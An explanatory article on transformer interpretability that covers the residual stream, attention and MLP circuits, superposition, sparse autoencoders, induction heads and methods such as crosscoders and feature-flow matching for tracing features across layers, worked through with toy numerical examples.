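# How transformers build features across layers, and how those circuits are traced

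## What are layers, features and circuits in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It takes in text, processes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96) and outputs a prediction of what comes next. Some predictions seem to need more than one step. To complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, unless it memorized the answer from similar training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this prompt to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model answered correctly, and their tracing suggested that it used both the two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Explaining the two-step route requires finding where in the stack each step happens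 and how "Texas" gets from the layer that produces it to the layer that uses it.

The model learned both steps during training. Developers choose the training procedure, which sets the model's numerical weights without anyone specifying what each weight is for. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations the trained weights perform.

### From token to prediction

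A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table, the embedding, maps each token to a vector, which is a list of numbers hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and every later layer reads from the result.

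The description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position through a nonlinear function. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream that enters layer $\ell$ and express the layer as two additions:

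$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives the stream after $L$ layers as a plain sum, with $h_0$ the embedding:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\Big).$$

Both formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each part reads it. For a fixed input, researchers can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights.

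After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to unembedding and could only learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every deeper model also contains this direct path, as the $h_0$ term of the sum.

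Because layers add to the stream, what earlier layers wrote stays in place. Suppose the stream at the token "Dallas" has only three coordinates, standing for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and starts at (1, 0, 0). An MLP that responds to "Dallas" adds (0, 2, 0), and the stream becomes (1, 2, 0). A later layer can now use "Texas", "Dallas" or both. To remove "Dallas", a layer would have to add (−1, 0, 0). Elhage and colleagues saw hints that trained models contain MLP neurons that cancel what they read, because their output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights.

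### Attention heads and MLPs

The arithmetic of an attention head splits into two parts that researchers can study separately. At position $i$ the head outputs

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V h_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the small space in which the head works and the four matrices $W$ are learned weights. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK circuit (for query and key). It compares the current position with each earlier one and so fixes the attention pattern $A$, that is, where the head looks. The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit (for output and value), which fixes what the head copies from a position once it attends there.

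In the toy example, a head at the last token, "is", might have scores of 2 for the position of "Dallas" and 0 for one other position. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the OV circuit copies only the "Texas" coordinate, which is 2 at "Dallas" and 0 at the other position, the head adds 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 units of "Texas" to the stream at "is".

Separating the QK and OV circuits can cause errors that are predictable from the weights alone. In one-layer models without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit lets both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and the OV circuit makes "keep" promote both "mind" and "bay". Because the OV circuit has no access to the attending word, the same head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The separation also means that if a researcher records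 the attention pattern and holds it fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream. The tracing behind the Dallas result relies on this linearity.

An MLP works on one position at a time. In its standard form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_1$ feeds one neuron, and the matching column of $W_2$ is what that neuron adds to the stream when it fires. The nonlinearity lets a neuron respond to a combination. Say that another head has copied one unit of "capital" to the last position, and that a neuron there computes ReLU("Texas" + "capital" − 2). With 1.76 and 1 it outputs 0.76; with either input alone it outputs zero. If the neuron adds five units of "Austin" for each unit of its own activation, and the unembedding reads that amount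 off as the logit, "Austin" gets a logit of 3.8. It is then about 45 times as probable as a token whose logit is zero.

A real model would spread each of these quantities over many coordinates and neurons, but the roles of attention and MLPs shown here are roughly right. Attention moves "Texas" to the place where the model uses it, and MLPs convert Dallas to Texas, then Texas and capital to Austin.

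### Features, and why neurons are a poor guide to them

Unlike the coordinates of the toy stream, those of a trained model have no labels. Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs exactly the same, so there is no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to mean something. A direction, which is a particular mixture of coordinates, may have a meaning. A feature is usually defined as a direction or unit in the model's activations that responds to one recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is about Texas". Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing the feature change the model's behaviour with respect to that property.

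Inside an MLP, by contrast, the neurons are natural units because $\sigma$ acts on each one separately, though a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. The terms "feature" and "circuit" entered the field from work on neurons in image classifiers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined a network called InceptionV1 and found families of neurons that respond to curves, each neuron to one orientation. It also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case in a small one-layer transformer, where a single neuron fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

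Researchers call neurons with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. The connections between these neurons are very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another neuron with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between meanings.

The most influential explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. Dimensions are certainly scarce in the residual stream. One MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

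An example with three features in two dimensions shows how the packing works. The features are arrows of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0. When the first two are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come through at half strength. The scheme is useful as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. It also produces polysemantic units, since all three features have a component along the horizontal axis of the plane.

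Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models, and Bricken and colleagues showed that neurons can mix meanings without it. For example, a model might have a single on-off neuron and face four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model has to split its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two of the situations, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron. More recent work disputes whether neurons are as mixed as the field assumed.

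A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues used SAEs of this kind to break the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token.

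### Circuits, and how to intervene on them

A circuit is a set of features or components together with the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Olah and colleagues described an early example in InceptionV1. From the weights, they found that its curve neurons take input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers, and feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. They understood these connections well enough to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand and get something that behaved much like the original. In a transformer, the nodes of a circuit may be whole attention heads and MLPs or individual features. Some researchers look for one circuit that carries out a task across a whole dataset, while others look for the circuit that produces the model's response to a single prompt.

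Examining weights and activations gives researchers only a hypothesis about what a circuit does. To test it, they change something inside the model as it runs and see how the output changes. They commonly do this in three ways.

Ablation removes an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value. Some attention heads continue repeated sequences. For example, after "A B C A B", they raise the probability of "C". Ablating these heads in small attention-only models makes the models worse at picking up patterns from their input, which is evidence that this ability depends on the heads.

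Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Barez and colleagues define the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement and $M$ is some measure of the output, often the gap between two logits. If "Austin" leads "Sacramento" by 4 in the normal run and trails it by 1 after the patch, the effect is 5. Lindsey and colleagues carried out a version of this with features. They suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on "California" features, which they had identified on a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

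Steering means scaling a feature up or down. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for a possible rhyme word such as "rabbit" can become active at the line break, before the second line begins. Turning those features down at the line break and turning up a feature for "green" changed the probability of the final word. The same change at any other token had no effect.

If ablating a component damages a behaviour, the component was necessary for that behaviour, at least on the inputs tested. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the component was unused, because models often have redundant routes to the same output.

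### Represented, built from, used for

To find "Texas" in the residual stream halfway through the model, a researcher would usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations at one layer. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from that layer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cautions that probes detect correlations and do not identify causal variables. The information may be present in the stream without any later layer reading it.

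The probe doesn't show how the model produced "Texas". An MLP may have produced it from "Dallas" at that same position, or a head may have copied it from elsewhere in the text, and the probe would give the same reading in both cases. How the model uses "Texas" is a separate question. It might help to select "Austin", or it might only raise the odds of Texan words in general. Sharkey and colleagues likewise treat the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate things to explain.

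Researchers trace features through a model's layers to try to establish these causes and effects. Each link they find, such as one from "Dallas" to "Texas", is part of the cause of the later feature and part of the effect of the earlier one.

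## How does a later layer build on an earlier one?

An earlier layer can affect a later one only through the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can compute from the weights how strongly any component feeds any later one. Elhage and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight.

### Virtual weights

Take two MLP neurons in different layers. When the earlier neuron fires with strength $a$, it adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is its output vector. The later neuron takes the dot product of its own input vector $r$ with the whole stream. Writing $h_{\text{rest}}$ for everything else in the stream gives

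$$r^\top h = r^\top(h_{\text{rest}} + a\,w) = r^\top h_{\text{rest}} + a\,(r^\top w).$$

The number $r^\top w$ is the virtual weight between the two neurons. For whole layers, the virtual weights form the matrix $W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$, which is the later layer's input weights times the earlier layer's output weights.

In the toy stream with coordinates for "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", a neuron that responds to "Dallas" might have the output vector (0, 2, 0). A later neuron with the input vector (0, 1, 1) reads "Texas" and "capital", so the virtual weight between the two neurons is 2. If the later neuron's input vector were (1, 0, 0), it would read only "Dallas" and the virtual weight would be zero. The virtual weights between two attention heads can easily be zero too, since a head often works in only 64 or 128 of the stream's dimensions.

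The formula is the same whether the two neurons are one layer apart or thirty, but it covers only the direct connection. If a layer in between responds to "Texas" by adding (0, −2, 0), the later neuron receives 2 from the earlier neuron and −2 from that layer. The net effect is zero, although the virtual weight is still 2.

Connections can also run between positions. If a head carries the first neuron's output from position $j$ to position $i$, the later neuron receives $a\,A_{ij}\,r^\top W_O W_V w$, which depends on how strongly the head attends from $i$ to $j$ on that input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to learned features instead of neurons, and separates direct paths through the residual stream, paths through attention heads, and indirect paths through other features. A large virtual weight between two features doesn't prove that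 the model uses the connection, because the features may never be active together.

### Three ways for attention heads to compose

An attention head reads the stream for its queries, its keys and its values, and an earlier head can affect any of these.

In query composition, an earlier head's output at the current position changes the later head's query. In key composition, the earlier head's output at the source positions changes how well those positions match the query. In value composition, the earlier head's output at a source position becomes part of the content that the later head moves to the current position.

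To measure each kind from the weights, Elhage and colleagues multiply the relevant matrices and compare the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. With $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the score for key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2 is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\, W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{2}$, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{2}$ in its place. If head 1 wrote along a single direction and the keys of head 2 read along a single direction, the score would be the absolute cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the score expected by chance.

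Two heads that compose through values act like one new head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product $A^{2}A^{1}$ and its OV circuit is the product $W_{OV}^{2}W_{OV}^{1}$. If each head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token, the pair moves information from two tokens back with weight 0.81. Two layers of 12 heads contain 24 heads and 144 possible pairs with one head from each layer.

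Elhage and colleagues tested whether virtual heads matter in a two-layer model without MLPs. They recorded all attention patterns and kept them fixed for later runs. They first ran the model without adding any head's output to the stream, leaving only the direct path from embedding to prediction. Each head therefore computed its output from the embeddings alone. They saved these outputs and added them to the stream on the next run, which included the effects of individual heads but not of virtual heads. Restoring the virtual heads improved the model's predictions only slightly. Elhage and colleagues suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The test doesn't measure composition through queries and keys, because the recorded attention patterns already include its effects.

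### An induction head, step by step

Composition through keys explains how some attention heads, which Elhage and colleagues call induction heads, continue repeated sequences. For example, when the text so far is "Aunt Mabel laughed. Aunt", an induction head helps the model predict "Mabel".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "Mabel" now contains both "Mabel" and a tag meaning "the token before me was Aunt", in different subspaces.
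2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the last token, "Aunt". Its QK circuit compares this query with the tags, and the tag at "Mabel" matches.
3. The OV circuit reads the token itself at that position and ignores the tag. It copies "Mabel" to the last position, where the unembedding turns it into a higher logit for "Mabel".

With a score of 4 for a match and 0 otherwise, the numbers are as follows.

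| Position | Token | Tag after the first layer | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Mabel | Aunt | 4 | 0.93 |
| 3 | laughed | Mabel | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | . | laughed | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | Aunt | . | 0 | 0.02 |

A one-layer model could not do this, because its key at position 2 would come only from the embedding of "Mabel", which holds no information about the token before it. If the head matched "Aunt" to "Aunt" directly, it would attend to position 1, copy the token there, and predict a second "Aunt".

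In symbols, if the previous-token head puts all its attention one position back, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ contains the term

$$h_i^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, h_{j-1}.$$

The key-composition score measures the product of matrices in the middle. For an induction head, this product has to give high values when the tokens at $i$ and $j-1$ are the same.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account in two ways. First, they fed the model sequences of random tokens, each repeated three times, so that it could not rely on which words usually follow which. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier match. Second, they examined the eigenvalues of the matrices, expressed as maps from tokens to tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens is mapped onto more of itself, as matching and copying require, and the induction heads had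 strongly positive eigenvalues for both. The researchers had picked these heads for their high composition scores, but those scores measure only size, so the selection did not force the eigenvalues to be positive. A more serious weakness is that a matrix can have all positive eigenvalues and still lower the score of some tokens when it should raise it.

The original diagram of composition scores also contained an error, which Elhage and colleagues later traced to a bug in their software. In the corrected version, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Information about several preceding tokens is useful when a token has had more than one successor. If the text has mentioned both Aunt Mabel and Aunt Ruth, an induction head that matches only on "Aunt" splits its attention about evenly between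 the names. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem and cites earlier reports of induction heads that seem to adapt to context.

The last "Aunt" attends to "Mabel" because of the earlier head's tag, but an attention pattern alone would show only that it attends there. Tracing methods that take attention patterns as given don't explain why either.

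### Making a new feature from two old ones

Attention heads move and match existing features, and MLPs can combine them into new ones. A simplified version of the toy neuron that promoted "Austin" computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Texas} + \text{capital} - 1.5).$$

A unit in a later layer can act as an AND of two inputs, outputting 0.5 when both are 1 and zero when only one is. Each input is the activation of an earlier component multiplied by its virtual weight to that unit.

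Without ReLU, the unit would output only a weighted sum of its inputs, so it couldn't compute a new feature such as "Texas AND capital". In a weighted sum, switching on "Texas" changes the result by the same amount whether or not "capital" is present. For an AND, that change must be zero when "capital" is absent and positive when it is present.

The unit acts as an AND only when its inputs have roughly the expected strength. If the "Texas" input is 1.76 and "capital" is absent, the unit still outputs 0.26. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 turns the unit into an OR, because either input alone can then make it fire.

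Real MLPs seem to build some features in this second way. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of features, computed from the stream just before an MLP, to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present on both sides, and those the MLP had newly computed, which were present only in its output. One of the new features responds to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for the individual words in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues report often seeing this move from specific instances to a more abstract concept, but they call the observation anecdotal and give no count.

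### What one unit cannot compute

Some combinations are out of reach for any single unit of this type, whatever its weights. Suppose a unit at the "=" sign of an addition problem receives one contribution from the first number, $a(x)$, and another from the second, $b(y)$. Its input before the nonlinearity is

$$p(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c.$$

Now add up the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3:

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = a(1) + b(4) + a(2) + b(3) + 2c = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

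If the unit fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, the left side is positive. The right side is then positive too, so at least one of its terms is positive, and the unit also fires on 1+3 or 2+4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint, and it rules out a unit that fires exactly when the sum is 5. The argument works for any firing threshold $\theta$, because if two numbers both exceed $\theta$, at least one of any other two with the same total must exceed it too.

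An intermediate layer removes the difficulty. Four units can each detect one pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}([x=1] + [y=4] - 1.5),$$

and likewise for 2+3, 3+2 and 4+1, where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. On 1+4 the first unit outputs 0.5 and the others output zero. On 1+3 all four output zero. A unit in the next layer that adds up the four outputs fires on the sums of positive whole numbers that equal 5, and on no others. Ameisen and colleagues found features of the pair-detecting kind when they traced 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

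If the stream represents the size of each number, the model can manage with three intermediate units. With $s = x + y$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s-6)$$

equals 1 when $s$ is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. At $s = 7$, for example, it is 3 − 4 + 1. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4)$ obeys the constraint, since it fires on 1+4, on 2+3 and also on 2+4.

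The constraint applies to single units whose inputs add. A whole MLP can still write a "sum is 5" direction into the stream by combining the outputs of several units, as in the expression above. The constraint also assumes that the contribution of one number does not depend on the other. An attention head whose pattern responds to both numbers could violate that assumption, since its QK circuit multiplies what it reads at two positions.

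### Four relations between an earlier and a later feature

Suppose researchers find related "Copenhagen" features at layer 3 and layer 10. The model may have carried the feature forward unchanged after layer 3 wrote it, or a layer in between may have amplified it by reading it and writing more of it.

Several layers may also have computed the feature jointly, each adding a share computed from the same original inputs. This is called cross-layer superposition. For example, the three units in the last expression could be in layers 3, 4 and 5. If none of them takes another's output as input, the result is the same as if all three were in one MLP. Lindsey and colleagues describe such layers as "almost parallel branches" and consider the arrangement natural when a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

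Finally, the later feature may represent something new that the model derived from the earlier one, as in the multi-step circuit that goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

We can't tell which of these has happened just by watching a feature grow through the layers. Lindsey and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all layers of an 18-layer model and found that many features build up gradually. They note that this fits cross-layer superposition, but that a feature produced at one layer and amplified at the next would look the same. An intervention can distinguish the cases. In the made-up example below, a researcher deletes what layer 3 wrote and lets the later layers recompute.

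| Relation | Layer 3 writes | Layer 5 writes | Strength at layer 10 | Strength after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried forward | 1 "Copenhagen" | nothing | 1 "Copenhagen" | 0 |
| Amplified | 1 "Copenhagen" | 2 "Copenhagen", because it read layer 3's output | 3 "Copenhagen" | 0 |
| Computed jointly | 1 "sum is 5" | 2 "sum is 5", from the original numbers | 3 "sum is 5" | 2 "sum is 5" |
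| Multi-step circuit | 1 "Texas" | 2 "Austin", because it read "Texas" | 2 "Austin" | 0 |

In the undisturbed model, the feature's strength rises from 1 to 3 under both amplification and joint computation. Deleting layer 3's contribution eliminates an amplified feature, but a jointly computed one loses only layer 3's share. The later feature in a multi-step circuit also disappears, so the deletion alone does not distinguish such a circuit from amplification. In a multi-step circuit, layer 5 writes a different feature from the one it reads, while in amplification it writes more of the same one. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at layer 3 of a multi-step circuit should therefore produce "Sacramento" later on, whereas replacing "Copenhagen" with "Oslo" in an amplifying chain should only produce more "Oslo".

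Real cases can mix amplification and joint computation. If layer 5 gets one of its two units from the original inputs and the other from reading layer 3, the deletion leaves a strength of 1. Amplification can also look like joint computation if another layer writes more of the feature once the first source is gone.

Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose answer is Denmark, using per-layer transcoders, which replace each MLP with a sparse substitute that predicts its output from its input. The graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. When they used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later ones, the Copenhagen chain collapsed into features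 at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it no longer shows the reinforcement, so it misrepresents the model's steps if that reinforcement really happens in the model.

A dictionary feature that spans many layers is also weak evidence of joint computation. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, examined crosscoders, dictionaries that read and reconstruct several layers at once, at eight points in each of four small language models. Judged by the size of its output weights, the average feature spanned more than seven of the eight points. But when they set the input from one point at a time to zero and measured how much each feature's activation changed, the average feature depended on about two. Output weights are therefore a misleading guide to what a crosscoder feature depends on. The models may still often compute features jointly, because the stream at each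 point already includes everything that earlier layers wrote, and a crosscoder can read a finished feature from a single point.

The deletion test also requires a researcher to recognise the same feature at different depths. Lindsey and colleagues found that a feature's direction is much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but drifts substantially even while the feature remains strong. Their comparison of the stream before and after an MLP suggests that this may be because MLPs write many features along a different direction without changing what those features respond to. A probe trained at layer 3 may therefore fail at layer 10 even though the stream still represents "Copenhagen".

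## How is one feature followed from layer to layer?

Researchers usually train a separate SAE on each layer of a model, and the resulting dictionaries don't share a numbering. Feature 512 at layer 10 might respond to Copenhagen while feature 512 at layer 11 responds to semicolons. The numbering is arbitrary because each training run starts from random weights and reordering a dictionary's features doesn't change its reconstructions. Layer 11 may have a Copenhagen feature under another number, two narrower ones, or none. To follow a feature through the model, researchers either match the dictionaries after training or train them so that their features correspond from the start.

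### Matching by direction

If a model carries a feature forward unchanged, the dictionaries at both layers should contain nearly the same direction for it. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore compute the cosine of the angle between a later feature's direction and each direction in an earlier dictionary, and match the later feature to the earlier one with the highest cosine. This requires only the dictionaries' weights, whereas matching features by how often they fire together requires running the model on a lot of text.

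A feature in the stream after a layer may come from the previous stream, the attention output or the MLP output. Laptev and colleagues compare the target direction $f$ with a dictionary for each and record the best cosine:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, A, M\},$$

where $R$ is the previous stream, $A$ the attention output and $M$ the MLP output. In the made-up example below, the target is feature 512 in the stream after layer 11, with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0).

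| Dictionary | Feature | Direction | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 10 | 512 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Stream after layer 10 | 77 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| MLP output at layer 11 | 9 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 |
| MLP output at layer 11 | 300 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |

The match in the previous stream is feature 77, not feature 512, and the scores are $s^{(R)} = 0.6$ and $s^{(M)} = 0.8$. The target direction equals 0.6 times feature 77 plus 0.8 times feature 9, which suggests that the MLP added something new to an existing feature.

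Laptev and colleagues call a feature "translated", or carried over, if only $s^{(R)}$ is high. They call it "processed", meaning the layer transformed it, if $s^{(M)}$ or $s^{(A)}$ is also high, and "newborn" if $s^{(R)}$ is low but one of the others is high. If all three are low, the method does not explain the feature. The cut-offs between high and low differ from layer to layer.

They applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They repeated the match one layer at a time to trace a particle-physics feature from layer 24 back to layer 0. At layer 17, the chain passes through a feature for gauge bosons, with a score of 0.48 for the previous stream and 0.79 for an MLP feature about gauge theories. A similar change occurs at layer 7, with scores of 0.30 and 0.82. Laptev and colleagues class both features as processed,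 but the one at layer 7 could just as well count as newborn. In some steering experiments, they cut chains wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5, which would break this chain at both layers.

Some feature always has the highest cosine similarity, so a chain can extend back past the layer where the original feature first appears. For example, at layer 0 the particle-physics chain reaches a feature whose published label mentions neglect or care in family relationships.

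Laptev and colleagues checked the matches against the model's activity on 1,000 text samples, looking at which of a feature's matched predecessors were active on the same token. Matched features with a high cosine similarity tended to be active together. However, the most common outcome was that none of the matched predecessors was active, which they attributed to sporadic activations or matching errors. The same feature could also have different active predecessors on different tokens, which comparing weights can't reveal.

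Cosine matching between neighbouring layers can follow a feature whose direction changes slowly, because the direction only has to be similar from one layer to the next. But Lindsey and colleagues found features that persist throughout a model while their direction changes rapidly. Cosine matching would fail to link such a feature across layers, and might repeatedly classify it as new.

### One dictionary for several layers

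When all layers share one dictionary, each feature has the same index at every layer, so researchers can read off its strength at each layer directly. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, built such a dictionary by training a single SAE on the residual stream from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example.

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that the layer varied between tokens. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on. For example, a feature might fire only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9, just as strongly, on another. The variance of its layer number is then zero on each token, but 9 when the two tokens are pooled. In their experiments, mostly on the small Pythia research models, the pooled variance was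 about a hundred times the single-token variance. Features were active at more layers in the larger models.

Drift is one possible explanation, because the dictionary gives each feature a single direction, so a concept whose direction changes across layers needs several features. However, the pattern remained similar when Lawson and colleagues first mapped every layer's stream towards the final layer's coordinates. The SAE also keeps only the 32 strongest features of each vector, so it can drop a feature that the stream still represents.

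Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens. The multi-layer SAE left 8 to 11% of the variance in the residual stream unexplained in the Pythia models, but 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

Crosscoders allow for drift. Each feature has its own direction at every layer, but a single activation that applies to all of them. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, Lindsey and colleagues compute

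$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} f + b^{\ell}.$$

A "Copenhagen" feature could have the direction (1, 0) at layer 3 and (0.6, 0.8) at layer 10. When its activation is 2, it adds (2, 0) to the layer 3 reconstruction and (1.2, 1.6) to the layer 10 reconstruction. The crosscoder treats the two directions as one feature because they are useful on the same inputs, even though their cosine similarity is only 0.6.

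This can make circuits much shorter. In a hypothetical case that Lindsey and colleagues describe, a model combines two persistent features into a third over a few layers. Separate SAEs would produce 13 features, mostly copies, while an ideal crosscoder would produce three. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a much lower evaluation loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

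But the single activation fixes the ratio between a feature's strengths at different layers, so a crosscoder cannot represent one feature that enters the stream at layer 3 on some prompts and at layer 8 on others. Such cases are common if the pattern that Lawson and colleagues found reflects how models work. The basic crosscoder also reads all layers at once, so its account of layer 3 may depend on information from layer 15.

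Lindsey and colleagues tried a restricted crosscoder, in which each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. It needed three to four times as many features to perform as well as the unrestricted version. Cross-layer transcoders apply the same restriction to MLP outputs. With a restricted crosscoder, a researcher can trace a feature's effect at layer 10 directly to the layer 1 activity behind it, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal account probably differs from what the model actually computes.

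Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, object that a crosscoder needs a separate encoder and decoder for every layer and makes it hard to adjust a feature at a single layer. Their alternative, RouteSAE, combines one shared SAE with a small router. For each token, the router adds up the stream vectors from the layers in the middle half of the model, uses the sum to score each of those layers, and passes the vector from the highest-scoring layer to the SAE.

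In tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features per token, RouteSAE produced 22.5% more interpretable features than baseline SAEs. GPT-4o also rated 100 features per method, and RouteSAE's interpretability score was 22.3% higher. A random router came second on this score, ahead of all the single-layer SAEs, so much of the improvement seems to come from training on several layers rather than from choosing the right layer. The crosscoder yielded about 200 features against more than 4,000 for RouteSAE, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their activation threshold probably doesn't suit crosscoders.

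RouteSAE is better for collecting features from different layers than for following one feature from layer to layer. It reads a single layer per token, so it can't measure a feature's strength at two layers for the same token. Shi and colleagues say the method is not yet optimised for discovering cross-layer features.

### Training features to predict the next layer

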